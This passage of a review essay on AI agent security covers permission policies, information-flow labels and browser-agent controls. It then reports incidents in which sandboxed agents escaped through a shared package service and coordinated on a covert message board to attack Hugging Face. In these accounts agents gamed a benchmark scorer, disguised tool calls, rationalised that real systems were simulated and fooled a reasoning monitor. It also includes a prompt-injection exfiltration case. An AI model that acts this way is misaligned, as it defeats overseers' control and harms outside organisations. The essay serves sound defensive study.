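*Conflux* proves that some gap between what the rules permit and what the user wants will always remain. For example, two tasks can have the same people, permissions and available actions. The rules permit paying both the printer and the insurer, but the first task calls for one payment and the second for the other. Software that knows only the permissions cannot choose correctly in both cases. The paper also proves that a defence which sees only the request and the text the model reads cannot guarantee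 blocking unauthorised actions, because an authorised person and an attacker can write identical words.

A useful agent therefore needs outside rules that define the permitted actions and a model that chooses among them. The remaining dispute is over how far the rules can narrow that choice before they start blocking the work.

### Who writes the rules

Users may not want to decide in advance what an agent is allowed to do, even though they know best what they want. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group decided on each action themselves, and another left the decisions to a reviewing model. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of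 four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the people asked to approve each action and 14.5 points less than the reviewing model. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the action came up. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, members had approved 133 when asked.

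The three designs differed in several ways, so the study cannot show which difference mattered. Eighteen actions were probably also too few to cause the approval fatigue seen among Claude Code users. An administrator who writes rules for a living might do better than Yan's participants, but would know less about which invoices are usual.

A model could instead write a new policy for each task. If it wrongly writes that the agent may pay anyone, the enforcing software will let the agent pay anyone, so the model is part of the trusted computing base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that nobody has an exact specification of the right policy, so nobody can prove that the model will produce it.

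Having a model write the policy is still safer than having one review each action, provided the policy-writing model receives only the user's request and finishes before the agent opens any email. An outside attacker then cannot put text in that model's input, and the main danger is an ordinary mistake. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes several recurring mistakes. Models silently drop qualifiers such as "for their team", or turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. The policy is still valid code, so a syntax check does not catch the error.

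Some systems let the model propose rules and have other software check them. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts rules from tool descriptions, records of harmless tasks and past attacks. A solver then checks the rules for gaps and contradictions by searching for cases that meet a set of logical conditions. Progent also uses a solver, to ensure that a policy update cannot give the agent more permissions without approval.

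*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports Progent's revised results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. This is good evidence that explicit rules need not reduce task completion much when the tools have well-defined functions. But a solver cannot check a condition that nobody wrote down. *ToolGuardian* (2026) accordingly describes its logical rules as an executable specification, not as proof that the policy is complete.

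### A standard for a correct policy

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard for judging a translation, which it calls mutual entailment. If N is the request in natural language and P is the formal policy, then for every action a and every state s that the system can reach,

N permits a in s if and only if P permits a in s.

The policy is too loose if P permits something that N does not, and the firm may lose money as a result. If P forbids something that N permits, the policy is too tight and an invoice goes unpaid. The firm might reasonably accept many more errors from a tight policy than from a loose one.

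Nobody can check this standard directly, because N is an ordinary English sentence and doesn't settle what is permitted in every state. The bookkeeper may never have considered whether a yearly insurance bill counts as "usual", and a colleague might disagree about it. Software that judged what N permits would also have to interpret the sentence, so its answers would be only probably right.

The paper suggests three ways to relax the standard, all of which are still research problems. Designers could fix the meaning of terms in advance, for instance with a list of trusted sites. They could restrict how people phrase requests and policies, which would make the comparison more reliable. Or they could build a translator with a known limit on how far its policy can depart from the request, even as the task changes. For the invoice agent, a form with fields for the supplier, the month and the maximum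 amount would remove most of the ambiguity, but the bookkeeper would have to do some of the same work as filling in the bank's payment form.

### When every label becomes restrictive

Information-flow control, which CaMeL uses, has a different problem, which researchers call label explosion or label creep. Nobody can yet reliably trace which inputs affected a model's output, so the output keeps every input's label. Over a long session, the labels accumulate until the agent can do very little.

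If the invoice agent reads an email from the printing supplier and then looks something up in the payroll file, all its later output counts as untrusted and may go only to people allowed to see the payroll. The agent could not send the supplier a note confirming payment, even though the note would contain nothing about salaries. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that reading more documents cannot lift these restrictions, since another document can only remove permitted readers or lower the level of trust.

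In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested whether dividing the work among several agents would help. They simulated tasks of 20 tool calls, without a language model, and calculated the share of calls that either brought in a sensitive label or ran under one. This share shows how many calls a policy might block, but not how many tasks would fail.

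Labels spread least when agents could pass data directly to whichever agent needed it. Adding agents also helped, but it created more connections to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, while 20 have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread further. Even the ideal layout left many calls under sensitive labels, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need a safe way to remove labels.

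### Finer labels and controlled exceptions

One remedy is to label smaller pieces of what the model reads, such as single messages or the text from each website. This helps only if the system can also tell which pieces affected the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests removing an input and seeing whether the agent's actions change. If the payment note comes out the same without the payroll file, the note might not need the payroll label. Researchers might also trace an input's influence inside the model. The paper presents both methods as directions for research. A method that missed some influence would let data leak.

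Controlled exceptions are closer to practical use. Declassification permits a particular release of sensitive data. Endorsement accepts a particular piece of untrusted data, which the firm needed for its invoice amounts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, tests endorsement in an agent called Prudentia. If an email lists ten jobs, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. It also tells the planning model which labels and rules apply, so the model can avoid steps the policy would block.

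The paper reports that earlier systems of this kind completed up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than an unprotected agent. It argues that this comparison is unfair because the protected agent had no human help, while the unprotected one acted as if a person had approved everything. The table instead shows the share of tasks each agent completed without needing any approval, using OpenAI's o3-mini.

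| Agent | Tasks completed with no human approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Asks only when labels break a rule | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text from the planner | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks overall, 73.2% against 75.7%. These results assume that people always decide correctly, but Yan's participants often did not. A mistaken endorsement could be worse than a mistaken approval because it would lead the planner to treat the attacker's text as trusted.

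Kravchenko and colleagues' system, also called APPA, makes narrower exceptions. An approval covers one exact tool call and does not change the labels. The agent can also open an untrusted page in a temporary copy of its session. The copy can return only values of a preset type, such as a number within a range or a choice from a list, and the main session can then continue without the page's label. As with CaMeL's reading model, the returned value could still be false, so the firm has to decide whether to trust it.

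On a benchmark of office tasks, APPA completed 88% with GPT-5.6 Luna. It completed 56.5% without the temporary copies and 35.0% without its suggestions for clearing a blocked action. Attacks failed against all three versions. Across two benchmarks and three models, Kravchenko and colleagues recorded no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. Those runs repeated only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be. They still indicate that much of the lost usefulness comes from systems that can only refuse.

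### Files that left through an approved address

A rule about who may read a file also has to identify the recipient, and a network address may not be enough. Anthropic learned this from an outsider's report about Claude Cowork.

In the reported case, the folder that a user had shared with Cowork contained a malicious file with hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files in the folder to that account through Anthropic's API. The network proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list. Anthropic says the sandbox "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

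Anthropic's engineers meant only to let Cowork reach the service it runs on, but by approving the address they also allowed every function behind it. They made this mistake with their own company's service, which they presumably understood well. A small firm that approves someone else's website will usually know far less about what the site can do.

The company fixed the problem with a second proxy, inside Cowork's virtual machine, which inspects requests to the API and passes only those that carry the session token issued to that machine. This lets Cowork's normal traffic through but blocks requests that use an attacker's key. The rule now restricts both where the data goes and whose account the agent uses. The check works for only one service, so if the approved list also contained a file-sharing site, someone would have to learn how that site identifies accounts and write another check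 for it.

### Policies for browser agents

Much recent work on browser agents starts from the same-origin policy, the browser rule that keeps websites' data separate. An agent can bypass this policy by reading several sites. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found that they handled the policy very differently. In the least restrictive browser, a malicious site could use a successful prompt injection to bypass the policy.

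Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, found that agentic browsers often violated the same-origin policy even when nobody was attacking them. Their remedy, SOPGuard, requires approval before the agent sends data from one site to another. They report that it enforces the policy with little delay and without making the agent less useful.

*SPIDES* (2026) argues that website limits are the wrong main defence for browser agents. In one of its test tasks, the agent checks a discount by copying a product's name from a deal site into a shopping search engine. This is harmless, but a website limit requires approval for it because the data moves between sites. In an attack on a social network, the agent reads a private message telling it to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. A website limit allows this because both fields are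 on the same site. The lists of permitted sites that Parker describes for Chrome have the same weakness, so they would not stop a fraudulent payment on the bank's site.

Meng and colleagues' system, ceLLMate, makes finer distinctions by checking the requests that the browser sends to a website rather than the agent's clicks. Forbidding the agent to open a site failed in an early test because the agent reached the site through a search engine. But ceLLMate can recognise a request to place an order however the agent came to send it.

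This approach requires each website's developers, or someone else the user trusts, to publish a list of what requests to the site do and a set of ready-made permissions, such as "view the cart" or "buy up to a given amount". A model reads the user's task and picks the fewest permissions needed to complete it. The user confirms them, and the browser enforces them for the session.

Choosing permissions from a list is easier for a model than writing a policy from scratch. Across 209 shopping, travel and programming tasks, each of three models chose exactly the right permissions at least 94% of the time in every category. They did less well on 32 shopping tasks that also needed a value, such as a price limit, getting both the permissions and the value right 81% to 97% of the time. One model confused a wish list with a shopping cart. Such mistakes are rare enough for the method to be useful, but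 a firm running hundreds of tasks would see them regularly and would depend on the person confirming the permissions to catch them.

To test whether ceLLMate enforces its limits, Meng and colleagues ran 12 scripts that acted as a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, a site for managing code. The real task needed permission only to read and write issues, but the scripts tried actions such as deleting projects and stealing access tokens. ceLLMate blocked all 12, and page loading took 7% to 15% longer. It would not have blocked a harmful comment, because the task allowed comments. The researchers did not measure how many ordinary tasks an agent could complete under these limits.

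ceLLMate would block the bookkeeper's request. "Pay the usual invoices" doesn't specify a website, and the system grants no permissions when the site is unclear. The bank would also have to publish its list for the request to work.

Prudentia did better still in the browser. On WASP, a benchmark of injection attacks on websites, attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. But the user's tasks were to post a given comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read a stranger's text to decide what to do, as an invoice agent must when it takes the amount from an email.

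### Narrow agents

If nobody can write a good policy for a general-purpose agent, a firm could use agents that each do one task. Vardanyan argues for this after running a commercial browser agent for a year, and considers general-purpose autonomous browsing fundamentally unsafe. An agent that moves customer records between two systems needs access only to those systems, and its developer can write that rule once, before any user types a request.

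Vardanyan describes three common types of agent. An assistant agent can read and summarise pages but cannot click or type. A research agent can search and follow links on approved sites, but code stops it from using buttons with words such as "send" or "delete". A data entry agent can fill in particular forms and often cannot leave the site. The software can also remove parts of a page before the model sees it. For example, a recruiting agent on LinkedIn would never receive the user's private messages and so could not leak them.

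The argument fits the other evidence well. Progent lost little usefulness with well-defined tools, and Gregory and colleagues found that labels spread less when a few agents held the sensitive tools. Vardanyan's own evidence comes mostly from experience. The agent passed 45 of 53 challenges on the WebGames benchmark, but that measures skill with web pages, not whether the limits hold. Some of the suggested limits are also crude. A rule triggered by the word "transfer" would interrupt every bank transfer the invoice agent was supposed to make and miss a payment button labelled "Continue".

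A narrow invoice agent could read bills from approved suppliers and prepare payments up to a limit for each one. The firm could write that policy in an afternoon. The agent would stop when a supplier changed banks, moved its bills to a new portal or sent an unusually large one, and the bookkeeper would have to take over. Passing those cases to another agent with wider access would bring back the problem of handoffs and require a policy on what the second agent may do. Without a second agent, the bookkeeper would get no help with the invoices that take longest, which may be acceptable where a mistake could empty the account.

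## Whether outside boundaries hold against capable agents

A narrow agent is safer only if it can't get past the limits its developer has set. An agent that is good at finding security flaws could attack the software that enforces those limits, as well as make mistakes within them.

### Why some people expect containment to fail

Some people who work on advanced models expect a capable enough agent to escape any enclosure that still lets it do useful work. If they are right, safety has to come from models that would not try to escape, or from not deploying the most capable models.

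Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many employees of both companies doubt whether their strongest internal models are safe to release. The report draws on more than two dozen sources. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, summarises their accounts of models that were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are reportedly debating whether to keep such models for internal use, offer only narrow products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful ones. Outsiders cannot examine these models, so the report is better evidence of how worried the staff are than of what the models can do.

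The argument does not require a malicious agent. A useful agent needs connections to other systems, and every connection runs through software that probably contains flaws nobody has found. The agent needs only one path that the defender failed to close. Developers also run many copies. If 10,000 agents each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. That agent could then tell the others. Copies of a model tend to make the same choices, so their chances are not really independent, but a more capable model or a longer run would raise each agent's chance. An agent might also persuade a person to let it out, which better software would not prevent.

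Alignment may not be a dependable alternative to containment. Fortune (2026) reported a warning in September that researchers cannot reliably align these systems and have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". If neither approach is dependable, that is a reason to withhold the models.

OpenAI briefly slowed the release of its Astra model in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards.

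Withholding a model from the public may not be enough. Anthropic said in response to Mills's report that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, supports that claim, because most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

### How isolated agents reached Hugging Face

In May 2026, OpenAI was training agents in separate sandboxes. Many had no direct internet access but could install software through a shared internal package service. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one training task depended on online files that its agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed, but left a file on the service. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note asking whether any other agent had it.

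Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. They did not have to break in, because OpenAI had given them a shared login for installing software. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw in the service that let them reach the internet.

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
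|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use both |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to a cyber test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Evidence that agents had gained administrator control of the package service | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it with several fixes and resumed testing on 7 July |

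By the third warning, OpenAI had the relevant information but had not connected it. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. The rebuild wiped the board and closed the flaws that staff knew about, but within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet again and started a new board.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent got out through the package service instead.

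METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the scale of what followed. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program using one specified flaw. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

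The agents found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online and combined them with flaws in the company's own systems. They ran code on 41 of its production workers (the programs that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several groups of servers.

Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had ended it. OpenAI made the connection after an alert about a separate intrusion into its own infrastructure.

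### Impossible tasks and goals taken from peers

The benchmark had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the board.

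Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that an automated scorer would check how they got it. Most of them broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked, rather than to find answers. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

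Each agent that found the board had its own task and no instruction to help the others. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack still joined in. One agent organised much of the earlier work and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR sampled 30 runs at random and found that nine had received work traceable to that agent. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of success but give the others useful information, and one reasoned, "We should obey collective."

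Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but continued, giving as its reasons "task impossible, peers doing it". When a parent agent delegates to a sub-agent, the harness can check the request, but here the requests came through a channel that OpenAI had not built and that no check covered. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training models to collaborate through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents had also improvised their own channels and been rewarded for it.

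A few agents held back. One declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher from a compromised system, though METR thinks this agent probably took part in the attack. METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. These figures are somewhat uncertain because METR had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and warns that the model's summaries may have been too charitable.

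The investigations also differ on whether the agents falsified their records. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent made a tool call appear to do something other than what it did. All of these were apparently small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if the monitors read a different record from the one METR received.

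### Boundaries that were never there

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says that Anthropic and Meta reported "similar sandbox escape behavior". That description is misleading for Anthropic, because its models used an internet connection that someone had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, begun after OpenAI's disclosure. In six runs, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Irregular, an outside company, had supplied the test environments. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

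In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

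Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this does not measure how often Claude misuses an open connection, because Anthropic has not said how many runs had one. The review also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. That search found all four incidents and no others of similar severity.

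The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across 10 of 122 test runs in July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI says no agent escaped its sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems. Staff discovered the incident three days after it began and contained it within about an hour.

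| Case | The limit on internet access | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In place, but with unknown flaws in a shared service | Broke through |
| Anthropic | Missing by mistake | Used an open connection to attack real systems |
| AISI | Deliberately left out | Used permitted access for actions nobody had approved |

Only the OpenAI case is direct evidence that capable agents can defeat a containment system. The other two cases are evidence of how models behave when nothing contains them, so they count against relying on the model alone. They also show that a developer can be wrong about whether a boundary exists, which is a practical weakness of outside controls even if those controls work perfectly when configured properly.

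### Whether the models stopped by themselves

Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. In July, the company took this as a hopeful sign and called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, since the models had been instructed to attack something and falsely told that they were offline.

Anthropic has since withdrawn much of that interpretation. When it restarted the research model from earlier points in the same run, the model usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck. In the comparable evaluation incidents involving Google's Gemini models, models that stopped also did so only after gaining access. A model that stops at that point limits the damage but has already crossed the boundary.

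Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool results without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that they came from real systems. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

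In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they may behave better on real systems. But a 30% rate would still be far too high for a security boundary.

### What the missing safeguards would have done

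None of these incidents tested the full set of model-level safeguards that customers get. The OpenAI agents ran without the company's production classifiers, system prompts or automatic reviewer, and Anthropic and AISI had also switched off cyber classifiers. The Claude models still had their usual safety training. The incidents are therefore better evidence about training on its own than about training combined with filters.

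Both companies later tested whether the missing safeguards would have helped. OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could cut agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and that the auto mode classifiers would have blocked two of them.

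These are good results for the model layer, although the companies already knew what kind of behaviour to look for. If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain. That could still be enough, since a single agent found both the exposed logins and the first way into Hugging Face's systems. But an agent with so few peers might never have found a board to join.

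One of Anthropic's monitors checks a model's reasoning after a run for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated and nobody was at risk. The permission reviewer in Claude Code doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which protects it from being misled in this way.

### The reply from systems security

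*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the Hugging Face incident shows incomplete mediation, not that containment is impossible. The details largely support this. The network controls blocked the agent that tried to connect directly, but the package service could make outside requests on an agent's behalf, so it was effectively part of the boundary. It was also a large, complicated product, and agents from unrelated tasks shared one login to it. A small service that could only supply approved packages would have given them much less to attack.

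OpenAI draws a similar lesson and now wants several independent controls behind each security goal. Suppose a group of agents can defeat each of three controls 10% of the time. If the controls fail independently, the agents will defeat all three 0.1% of the time. If all three depend on the same service, the figure could be close to 10%, because one flaw in that service may defeat them all.

But the reply is hard to refute, since after any escape someone can find a path that nobody was checking. It would be more convincing if a developer named the trusted parts in advance, let capable agents attack them for a fixed period and published the result. The agents also kept finding new flaws after OpenAI had fixed the known ones, as people who doubt containment would predict. Some of the weak points were ordinary, such as the recently published operating system flaw that agents exploited in the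 later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure. Even long-tested components therefore protect a developer only if someone keeps them up to date.

### A hardened network in December

AISI has since tested newer models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that experts had tried to make secure (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The network had been through a design security review and, unlike the networks in many such tests, had no planted way in.

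GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations must reassess their resilience now. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 runs it completed before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last one, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, failed every time.

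The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. At Hugging Face, by contrast, defenders eventually noticed the agents and shut them out. A company network also offers far more to attack than a sandbox for one agent, because it has to serve many people and programs.

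Even with those allowances, this is the best evidence for the view that containment will get harder. A design review and the absence of known holes were not enough, and models went from no successes to a perfect record in only a few months. A developer who tested a sandbox against GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer should not assume it would hold against GPT-6.2 Astra.

Current models still cannot break some systems under test conditions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on tests that include real software and hardware, in which neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge rated "Elite". But GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated "Hard", up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so these results give little assurance about next year's models.

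The bookkeeper's firm is much safer if the bank enforces the payment limit than if a program on the agent's computer does, provided that the agent's own login can't raise the limit. An agent that takes over the computer can remove a limit enforced there. To remove the bank's limit, it would have to break into the bank's systems or obtain a login with permission to change the limit.

### What the developers changed

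OpenAI first changed its outside controls. It removed the package service from the research environment and now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, with two separate layers of network limits. It has also barred this code from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, although some of it may use a controlled service that supplies stored web content.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning sign. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That rule would probably have stopped the test that on-call staff allowed to continue on 27 June. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

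Anthropic has hardened its test environments, increased monitoring and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but still wants Claude to behave well when isolation fails. It has added tests for the behaviours it found, including a misconfigured task with no permitted solution, and is removing training exercises that reward those behaviours. It could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, although adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it on a separate test.

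AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is building monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It advises that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

OpenAI changed its models too. During training, it now uses more automated graders that discourage unsafe behaviour, and it has set thresholds at which staff must intervene. For GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. This matters because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement against users who ask for help with an attack, but it is weaker evidence that Astra would avoid a repeat of July, when nobody had asked the agents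 to attack Hugging Face.
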